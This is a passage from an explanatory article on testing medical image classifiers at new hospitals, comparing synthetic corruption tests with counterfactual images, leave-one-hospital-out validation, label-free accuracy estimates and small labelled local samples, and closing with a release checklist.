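Attempts to remove the hospital's pattern offer another sign that models use it. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* trained seven foundation models to give matching outputs for the same tissue under different stains and scanners. PathoROB scores rose for all seven, partly because the researchers used those scores to decide when to stop training. On one TCGA task, accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5.0 percentage points. It is unclear from the experiment whether the models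 lost a shortcut or useful biological information. A lost shortcut seems more likely to explain at least part of the fall, because every model's average AUC across 38 tasks from a different collection rose.

A model that has learned a shortcut would be accurate on both clean and corrupted images, because corruption often leaves the shortcut usable, but its accuracy would drop sharply at the new hospital.

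### Different patients and different labels

A model can give worse results at a new hospital because the patients differ, even if the new scanner doesn't affect its performance. Model A from the invented example correctly classifies 84.1% of ill patients and 84.1% of healthy ones. If half the patients at a hospital are ill, 84% of the model's positive results are correct, but this falls to 37% if only 10% are ill. Nothing about the images or the model has changed, so a corruption test would not detect the drop.

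Differences in labelling produce another pattern. If the new hospital's labels disagree with the old standard at random in 10% of cases, model A's measured accuracy falls to 77.3%. Other models lose accuracy too, and the gaps between them shrink by a fifth. Their true order stays the same but is harder to detect in a small test. Systematic disagreement, such as a stricter definition of pneumonia, can also change the order. An analyst might suspect labelling if performance falls mainly on findings that depend on judgement, as in the mammogram study by Moffett and colleagues.

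A lung cancer model called EAGLE shows how much a change of hospital can involve beyond a change of scanner. Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, trained it on slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to detect mutations in the EGFR gene. They then tested it at other institutions:

| Institution | Scanner | Slides | AUC |
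|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai, New York | Philips | 294 | 0.870 |
| Mount Sinai, New York | Aperio | 241 | 0.877 |
| Mount Sinai, New York | Pramana | 259 | 0.884 |
| Technical University of Munich | Two Aperio models | 76 | 0.808 |
| Sahlgrenska, Gothenburg | Hamamatsu | 95 | 0.772 |

The three scanners at Mount Sinai gave nearly the same AUC on largely the same slides, but the AUC at Sahlgrenska was about 0.10 lower. A test limited to scanner changes at Mount Sinai would have missed this drop. Scores for individual slides still differed between the Mount Sinai scanners, with correlations of 0.828 to 0.935, so a fixed cut-off might have flagged different patients depending on the scanner.

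The cause of the drop at Sahlgrenska is unclear. Its scanner was not one of the three used at Mount Sinai, its laboratory used a different gene-sequencing test to establish the correct answers, and all its samples came from surgery. The surgical samples should, if anything, have made the task easier, because on slides from its own hospital EAGLE did much better on primary tumours (0.90) than on tumours that had spread (0.75), and it tended to improve with larger tissue samples. Chance may also have contributed, since the margin of error with 95 slides is at least ±0.09 by a standard approximation.

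The gap between 0.90 and 0.75 also shows the effect of patient mix. A hospital that used EAGLE mostly on samples from tumours that had spread could expect a much lower AUC, even with the same scanner and stain.

### One new camera, twelve diagnoses

The same change of equipment can badly affect one diagnosis and barely affect another. In *From Canon to Nikon*, Tang (2026) ran retinal photographs from 8,524 patients in Brazil through a pretrained retinal model. Tang then trained simple classifiers for 12 tasks on the Canon images and tested the classifiers on other Canon images and on Nikon images. The table gives AUC for the classifier that did best in Canon validation.

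| Diagnosis | Canon | Nikon |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.940 | 0.946 |
| Macular oedema (swelling of the central retina) | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| Scar | 0.964 | 0.955 |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 0.976 | 0.909 |
| Hypertensive retinopathy (damage from high blood pressure) | 0.864 | 0.690 |
| Haemorrhage | 0.804 | 0.569 |

Seven of the 11 yes-or-no diagnoses changed by less than 0.05. Tang reports losses of 0.15 to 0.28 for haemorrhage and hypertensive retinopathy with logistic regression, although the detailed results include one of 0.13. The loss for haemorrhage is less certain because its margins of error on the two cameras overlap. A corruption score averaged over all the diagnoses could hide failures on these two.

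The photographs also differed in *image field*, the area of the retina that a photograph captures, and most corruptions do not imitate that difference. Specialists judged 18.6% of the Nikon images inadequate, compared with 8.8% of the Canon images. The main difference was in image field, which was inadequate in 15.8% of Nikon images and 4.8% of Canon images. Artefacts were equally rare on both. Focus was inadequate in 2.9% of Nikon images and 3.6% of Canon images, so adding blur would have tested something that hardly changed. These were pass-or-fail judgements, so they could have missed subtle differences in colour or sharpness.

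How much performance a classifier lost also depended on how it used the pretrained model's output. At the lowest resolution, AUC for haemorrhage fell from 0.794 to 0.601 with logistic regression but only from 0.785 to 0.749 with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. These estimates have wide margins of error, but the contrast was clearer in grading diabetic retinopathy. At all four resolutions, a support vector machine agreed with the specialists better on Nikon images than on Canon images, while gradient boosting agreed with them less well on Nikon images. This fits the theory of Miller and colleagues, in which the damage depends on how a model weights the features that change.

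Tang could not separate the effect of the camera from that of image quality, and the patients photographed with each camera may also have differed. The study shows what a corruption test would have to predict, but it did not include one, so we don't know how well such a test would have done.

### When a corruption does match the real change

These objections are much weaker when the main problem at the new site is blur, compression or noise. *CNN stability training improves robustness to scanner and IHC-based image variability* measured the effect of poor focus, which scanners do sometimes produce, on a model that outlines surface tissue in cervical samples. The model's AUC was 0.986 on ordinary scans and 0.919 on real out-of-focus scans. It was 0.928 and 0.905 on scans from two other scanner models, so poor focus lowered AUC about as much as a change of scanner. A blur corruption of the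 right strength is a sensible test for poor focus, and it would be reasonable to prefer a model that passed it.

Image defects also affected EAGLE. Its AUC on TCGA slides rose from 0.860 to 0.918 when Campanella and colleagues removed slides with the most severe artefacts, which hid the tissue structure. A synthetic corruption that hid tissue in a similar way might help a team choose a model for a laboratory with many damaged slides. The street-scene results for fog and snow suggest that how well the corruption matches the real defect matters more than how realistic any single image looks.

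Developers can also make a synthetic corruption match a real change by measuring that change first. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) replaces arbitrary colour changes with simulations of H&E, the standard pink and purple tissue stain, that aim to match known, measurable targets. If a new laboratory's slides are darker and more purple than the training slides, a developer can test that shift at its measured strength. The developer doesn't have to guess the shift's direction or severity, but the test covers only the properties that were measured.

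## What to test when labelled images from other hospitals are scarce

Besides simulating measured changes, a developer can use four approaches that rely on real images from outside the training hospital. They need very different data, and a developer may be able to use only one or two.

| Approach | Data needed | What it can show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual images | Many images from the old and new scanners, with diagnoses only for the old one | Whether a known change of scanner will help or harm a model | The generator changes too little, or alters signs of disease |
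| Leaving out one training hospital at a time | Labelled images from several hospitals, none of them the new one | How much models from one training recipe usually lose at an unseen hospital | The new hospital differs from all the others |
| Estimates from unlabelled images | Unlabelled images from the new hospital and a labelled clean test set | A warning that performance has probably dropped | The model is confident and wrong |
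| A small labelled sample | Expert labels for some of the new hospital's patients | Real performance at that hospital | Too few ill patients, or an unrepresentative sample |

### Generating images as if from the new scanner

A *counterfactual image* is a generated version of a real image that shows how it might look if one thing, such as the scanner, had been different. Stammel and colleagues make these images with a *deep structural causal model*, a neural network built around an explicit assumption about which attributes influence an image. The attributes are the scanner and the patient's sex for chest X-rays, and only the scanner for mammograms.

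The network has two halves. An encoder summarises an image as a set of numbers called *latent variables*, and a decoder rebuilds the image from those numbers and the attributes. Training maximises a score of roughly this form:

score = quality of the rebuilt image − β × distance of the latent variables from a reference distribution

The second term limits how much information the latent variables can carry. Without it, the encoder could store the scanner's appearance in them along with the anatomy. The decoder could then reconstruct the image without using the scanner attribute, so changing that attribute would have no effect. Stammel and colleagues raise β gradually at the start of training to help the network separate scanner appearance from anatomy.

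Converting a Philips X-ray into an IDC one takes three steps:

1. The encoder infers the latent variables from the image and its true attributes.
2. The researcher changes the scanner attribute from Philips to IDC and leaves everything else alone.
3. The decoder produces a new image from the same latent variables and the changed attribute.

The new image keeps the original diagnosis, so the researcher can convert the whole clean test set and measure how much each classifier's performance changes. Stammel and colleagues compared that change with the real change on the other scanner. The table shows the average prediction error, in average precision for chest X-rays and AUC for mammograms. The last column gives the error for whichever of their five generic corruptions predicted best, which nobody could have known in advance.

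| New scanner | Counterfactual images | Best generic corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Philips (chest) | 0.017 | 0.041 |
| IDC (chest) | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Senograph 2000D (breast) | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Lorad Selenia (breast) | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Clearview CSm (breast) | 0.003 | 0.013 |

Counterfactual images were clearly better for Philips and Clearview, and about the same or slightly worse for the other three. But they predicted the right direction on every scanner, including the rise on IDC that the corruptions missed. On the mammography machines they understated the loss, especially on the 2000D. When scanner and sex changed together, they had the smallest error in all four groups of chest X-ray models.

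### What the correlations leave open

The correlations look more impressive partly because they pool groups of models. For the two chest X-ray scanners, r was 0.93 and tau was 0.49. If the test ordered all 81 pairs across the two groups correctly, as the earlier calculation assumes, it ordered only 33 of the 72 pairs within a group correctly, slightly fewer than expected by chance. Those 81 pairs alone would give a tau of 0.53 if the rest were in random order.

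The assumption may not hold for every model, because Stammel and colleagues describe the direction of change for each group as a whole. If 10 of the 81 between-group pairs were wrong, 43 of the 72 within-group pairs would have been right, for a within-group tau of 0.19. But the two published correlations fit the assumption well. In a single normally distributed cloud of points, an r of 0.93 would go with a tau of about 0.76. The published tau is much lower, as it would be for two well-separated clusters if the order inside each were close to random.

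The same arithmetic gives a minimum for each of the other analyses, with no assumption about individual models:

lowest possible tau within groups = (pooled tau × all pairs − pairs across groups) ÷ pairs within groups

| Change | Groups of nine models | r | Pooled tau | Lowest possible tau within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray scanner | 2 | 0.93 | 0.49 | −0.08 |
| Patient's sex | 2 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
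| Scanner and sex together | 4 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Mammography scanner | 3 | 0.69 | 0.53 | −0.53 |

The paper reports 18 observations per analysis, but four groups of nine make 36, and nine mammography models on three machines make 27. The published p-values fit 36 and 27 better than 18.

There is some evidence that counterfactual images can rank models within a group when the patients' sex changes, alone or together with the scanner. They must have ordered at least 68% of the within-group pairs correctly when only sex changed, and at least about 63% when both changed. For a change of scanner alone, the pooled figures show only that the method can distinguish a harmful change from a helpful one, not that it can rank models.

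The comparison with generic corruptions is also uneven, because the generator must be trained on images from IDC scanners, though not their diagnoses, while a blur or contrast test needs no images from those scanners. A fairer comparison would be with another method that uses unlabelled images from the new scanner, but Stammel and colleagues did not test one. They limit their claim to "specific, represented distribution shifts", so the method is of little use for a scanner whose images were not used to train the generator.

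The chest X-ray data pose a subtler risk because pneumonia was about three times as common on one make of scanner as on the other. The generator receives the scanner and sex as attributes but not the diagnosis, so it could learn that images from one scanner tend to show more signs of pneumonia, and add or remove such signs when it changes the scanner. The original label would then be wrong for the new image. Stammel and colleagues name evaluation by radiologists as future work, and a developer should arrange it before relying on the results.

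A second, easier check is to pass each image through the generator without changing any attribute, then run the classifier on the result. If performance drops, the generator has damaged the images, and the developer should not attribute that part of the loss to the new scanner.

### Leaving out one training hospital at a time

A developer with labelled images from several hospitals can run external tests without collecting anything new. With five hospitals, the developer trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each hospital has been left out once. Each test is external only if the developer chooses the cut-off, the length of training and the image processing without using data from the left-out hospital.

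The best support for this approach comes from everyday images, where Wenzel and colleagues found that results on other real datasets predicted external accuracy better than corruption scores did. No medical study appears to have measured how well results at left-out hospitals predict the ranking at yet another hospital. Wenzel and colleagues also found that their calibration measure had a strong positive correlation with external accuracy on wildlife-camera images but a strong negative one on satellite images, which is a reason to test on one's own task rather than borrow a rule from elsewhere.

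Leaving out hospitals gives a range of losses, which helps support a claim about the size of the loss. Testing on four left-out hospitals can reveal that a recipe is fragile, but it can't guarantee that the recipe will be safe at the next one. Suppose a recipe loses 2, 3, 5 and 6 percentage points of accuracy at the four hospitals. The average loss is 4 points, but the standard 95% prediction interval for one more hospital runs from a gain of 2.5 points to a loss of 10.5. If the new hospital is like a random draw from the same population as the other four, there is a one in five chance that its loss will be the largest.

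A new hospital often differs systematically from the training hospitals. If all the training hospitals use Hologic mammography machines and the new one uses GE, leaving out one Hologic site at a time does not test the change of make. Where the data allow, the developer should also leave out all the hospitals that share a scanner make at once. Leaving out a specialist centre and then a general hospital would help show whether the patient mix matters.

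Leaving out one hospital at a time tests a training recipe rather than the particular model a hospital will install. The final model usually trains on data from all the hospitals, so it may do better than the tested models. It may also do worse, because with some recipes, changing the random seed produces models with equal clean accuracy but very different results on other data. Training with three or more seeds for each left-out hospital would show how much the results vary, but it would at least triple the training compute.

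The same runs can also test the corruption score. At each left-out hospital, the developer can calculate how well the corruption and clean scores each predict the ranking of the candidate models. If the corruption score does no better than the clean score at any of five hospitals, the developer has no reason to use it as a tie-breaker at a sixth. Few teams will have enough models for a precise answer, but a rough answer is still based on their own task and kind of model.

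### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled images

Most hospitals can supply unlabelled images long before anyone can label them. Several methods try to estimate accuracy from those images and the model's confidence. *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift* (2022) describes one of the simplest, which sets a confidence threshold using labelled images from the original hospital.

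Suppose a model is 90% accurate on the clean test images. The developer finds the confidence level that 90% of those images exceed, say 0.62. If 84% of images at the new hospital exceed 0.62, the estimated accuracy there is 84%. The method assumes that the share of images above the threshold will keep matching the share of correct answers, but a confidence of 0.62 doesn't have to mean a 62% chance of being right.

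In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) tested this idea and several refinements in a tool called MOVAL. They trained a skin-lesion classifier on one collection and estimated its accuracy on seven from other institutions. Their main refinement sets a separate threshold for each predicted class, because models tend to be overconfident about common diagnoses and underconfident about rare ones. Some versions also divide the model's raw outputs by a number, called the *temperature*, to make its probabilities less or more extreme.

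| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Average of the model's raw confidence | 20.8 |
| One temperature for all classes | 11.0 |
| One threshold for all classes | 8.3 |
| A threshold for each class | 6.0 |
| A temperature and a threshold for each class | 4.7 |
| MOVAL's combination of several methods | 3.9 |

These gains are useful, and raw confidence is too unreliable to use. But an average error of 3.9 points is still larger than the 3-point differences that often separate candidate models, and the error varied a lot between sites (standard deviation 3.8). Li and colleagues also chose different combinations of methods for different tasks, and a hospital without labels can't check which combination suits its own images.

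The estimates are worse for the measures clinics often care about most. Averaged over the skin-lesion task and two tasks with everyday images, MOVAL's combined estimates were off by 8.1 points for AUC, 15.8 for sensitivity (the share of cases the model catches) and 24.1 for precision (the share of positive results that are correct). These figures give rare classes as much weight as common ones, which makes estimation harder, but rare classes are often the dangerous ones.

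Confidence thresholds can also miss a drop in accuracy entirely. In the earlier invented example, model B relies on stain colour, and its accuracy falls from 84.1% to 73.9% under a new stain. The threshold method estimates its accuracy at the new hospital as 85.3%, a slight improvement. This happens because the new stain moves many healthy patients' scores further from the cut-off, which raises the model's confidence about them by more than its confidence about ill patients falls.

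A simpler check, the share of patients that Model B calls ill, would have revealed a possible problem. That share fell from 50% at the first hospital to 26% at the second. If the second hospital has reason to think that the disease is equally common at both, a fall that large needs an explanation. Li and colleagues recommend manual review or more labels when the estimated mix of diagnoses differs substantially from the original, when different confidence scores disagree, or when estimated performance falls below the acceptable minimum.

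All these methods depend on some relationship staying the same at the new hospital. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) says the usual assumption is that the images change but the relationship between image and label does not. It gives the example of *importance weighting*, which counts a labelled image from the old hospital more heavily if it resembles those at the new one. If the new hospital has more patients over 80, for instance, images from that age group get more weight. The labels still come from the old hospital, so reweighting cannot reveal that the new hospital's radiologists define pneumonia differently.

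Confidence adjustments fitted at one hospital may even make a model's confidence more misleading at another. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, fitted temperatures to two chest X-ray models on CheXpert images, then applied them to the models' predictions on MIMIC-CXR images. The adjustment made both models more confident in their wrong answers for both diagnoses. For a ResNet-50 detecting fluid around the lungs, average confidence when wrong rose from 0.721 to 0.764, while the usual measure of calibration error stayed at 0.181. The fitting set contained only 202 images. A larger set might have produced better temperatures, but it would still have come from a different hospital than the test images.

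Unlabelled images may be more useful for ranking models than for estimating their accuracy. In *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026) ranked six pretrained models on detecting pneumonia in PadChest X-rays, without using the PadChest labels for the score. They grouped each model's predictions by predicted likelihood of pneumonia. For each group, they trained two small classifiers, one with every image in the group labelled healthy and the other with every image labelled ill. In both cases, they took examples of the other class from the labelled images in the original dataset.

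They then tested both classifiers on labelled images from the original dataset. If a group contains mostly ill patients, the classifier that treats them as ill should do much better than the other. If the group is a mixture, neither assumption works well and the two classifiers score about the same. A model that separates ill from healthy patients therefore produces large differences, and the average difference is its score.

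With a small trained classifier on top of each pretrained model, Spearman's rho between this score and real AUC was 0.943 for all three original datasets. With six models, that means one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order. Ranking by AUC on the original dataset gave 1.000, 0.943 and 0.829, so the new method did worse on one dataset, tied on one and did better on one. When Larrea and colleagues cut the clean test set from the NIH collection to 100 images, the new method averaged 0.911 and the clean test 0.749. The new method seems most useful to teams whose clean test set is too small to rank models reliably.

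These results are promising but narrow. All three comparisons used the same external dataset, disease and models, including a general-purpose model that was easy to rank last. As an experimental control, Larrea and colleagues also matched the share of pneumonia cases in the PadChest sample to that in the original dataset. A hospital without labels couldn't do that, so the method needs to be tested without this matching.

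Other methods measure how far the new images are from the old ones, usually in the model's internal representation. A large distance is a reason to investigate, but Li and colleagues point out that estimating performance from it requires the old data each time, a second model trained for the purpose, or both. The distance also doesn't show whether the change affects the diagnosis. In Aubreville's study of tumour scanners, a general distance measure did not reflect large drops in performance.

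### Labelling a few hundred patients

Expert labels from the new hospital avoid most of these assumptions. The number of labels the hospital needs depends on the decision. Suppose it tests two models on the same patients to show that one is 90% accurate and the other 87%. Only patients whom exactly one model gets right help to distinguish the models. If these make up 9% of patients, the more accurate model must be right for 6% and the other for 3%.

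The usual approximation for the number of patients, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, is:

n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²)]² ÷ g²

Here d is the share of patients for whom exactly one model is right, and g is the gap in accuracy. With d = 0.09 and g = 0.03, the comparison needs about 780 independent patients. Testing each model on different patients would take about 1,770 per model. The table shows how quickly the required number changes.

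| Share for whom exactly one model is right | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 3 points | Gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 980 | 430 | 155 |
| 9% | 1,760 | 780 | 280 |
| 15% | 2,940 | 1,310 | 470 |

The developer can estimate d in advance by running both models on the clean test, although it may be higher at the new hospital.

A hospital that must install one of the two models can benefit from labels even if the difference between the models isn't statistically significant. With the same 3-point gap and 9% disagreement, the better model would score higher on about 84% of samples of 100 patients and 92% of samples of 200, counting each tie as half. By comparison, corruption scores ranked about 65% of model pairs correctly in the cervical-cell study, although the gaps between those models may have been quite different.

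For a rare disease, the number of patients who have it matters more than the total number tested. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, 300 random X-rays will include about 15 cases. That is too few to distinguish a sensitivity of 85% from 80%, but enough to detect a large drop. Suppose the hospital stops if the model finds fewer than 9 of the 15. A model with a true sensitivity of 85% would fail this test by chance about 0.4% of the time, while one whose sensitivity had fallen to 40% would fail about 90% of the time. The edema model that Chapagai and colleagues tested at Stanford, which caught fewer than 1% of cases at its old cut-off, would almost certainly have failed.

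The way a hospital chooses patients can bias the sample. If it labels only the images that the model flags, it will find none of the cases the model missed. Searching written reports can find more ill patients, but reports that clearly mention pneumonia may describe the easier cases. It is safer to take a random sample from recent weeks, then add extra cases and analyse them separately. The labels should follow the definition of disease that the hospital's doctors will use.

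If the hospital compares several models on the sample and keeps the best, that model's score will also be a little too high, because luck helps decide which one wins. The hospital can split the patients in two, choose the model on one part and report its performance on the other. If there are too few patients for that, it's better to rule out the obvious failures and accept that the remaining models are too close to rank.

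### What regulators ask for

Regulatory approval doesn't show whether a model will work at a particular hospital. In the United States, most AI devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, according to Hekler and Buettner. They cite an analysis of 521 authorised AI devices in which 144 had retrospective validation, 148 had prospective validation and 22 had randomised trials. A device in any of these categories may never have been tested at a hospital that supplied no training data.

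The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI devices in January 2025 that covers the whole life of a product, including performance tracking after release, but has not yet finalised it. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, and an FDA priority list places the final version of this document on its lower-priority B-list. The agency has already finalised *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which lets a company seek approval in advance for specified later changes to a device. A company that expects to retrain a model on labels from new hospitals could include the retraining in such a plan.

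The European Union's AI Act treats most medical AI as high-risk. Once the high-risk rules apply, developers will need a formal assessment before sale and instructions that include performance for specific patient populations and requirements for input images. Those instructions could help a hospital see how far its patients and scanners differ from the ones the developer tested. Hekler and Buettner describe the European approach as stricter than the American one, but a hospital under either system still has to find out how the model performs on its own images.

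### Deciding whether to release a model

A corruption test is better for ruling a model out than for showing that it is safe. If a hospital's scanner often produces slightly blurred images and a model fails on slightly blurred images, the team can see the problem without a correlation study. A model that passes the test could still fail at that hospital for other reasons. The team can use this difference when deciding whether to release a model, as follows.

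1. **Set the minimum first.** Before looking at any results, the developer and the hospital should agree on the measure, the cut-off and the lowest acceptable performance. They should also list what will change, including the scanner, its settings, the patients, the frequency of disease and the way doctors define it.

2. **Block models that fail on expected defects.** A corruption failure should stop a release if the hospital's images really have that defect, experts can still read them at that strength, and the model falls below the minimum at the clinical cut-off. A model should also stop here if a change that no doctor would notice, such as saving the file again, reverses many of its decisions. Failure on images that the hospital will never produce shouldn't count. If even experts can't read the image, the hospital needs a quality check that rejects it, whichever model it installs.

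3. **Don't promote a model because it passed.** A pass proves very little if the model trained on similar alterations, if the team measured only AUC, or if the main change is one that the corruptions don't imitate. It is also a weak reason to prefer one of several models with nearly equal clean accuracy, unless the same score has already ranked models well at left-out hospitals.

4. **Leave out the training hospitals in turn, if there are several.** A loss at any of them that would take the model below the minimum should delay release until the developer can explain it and show that the new hospital doesn't share the cause. If the new scanner is already in use somewhere, counterfactual images can help to show whether it is likely to do harm.

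5. **Run the model silently on the new hospital's images.** Doctors don't see the results at this stage. The team compares the share of patients flagged, the confidence scores and the estimated accuracy with those from the clean test. A large change means that the hospital should label images before going further. No change is not a pass, as model B's rising estimate shows.

6. **Label a local sample before the results affect patients.** This step is indispensable if the patients or the definition of disease differ, if the scanner or stain is new to the model, if the model will act at a fixed cut-off without a doctor checking each case, or if the earlier steps disagree. It is also indispensable if hospital and diagnosis were linked in the training data, since the model may have learned the link. A hospital might reasonably begin with a smaller sample if it closely matches a site where the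 model has already passed an external test and doctors will still read every image.

If the hospital can't pay for labels, it can run the model without showing clinicians its output while biopsies, follow-up scans and final diagnoses accumulate. These labels arrive slowly and over-represent patients who needed further tests, so the hospital should add a random sample of patients the model cleared.

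With 300 labelled local X-rays, the team could tell whether any of its five pneumonia models had stopped detecting pneumonia, but probably not which model was best. The hospital could then choose among the models that still worked on cost or convenience. Before collecting those labels, the team could have used the corruption scores to remove any model that failed on the blur or noise that the hospital's own machines produce.
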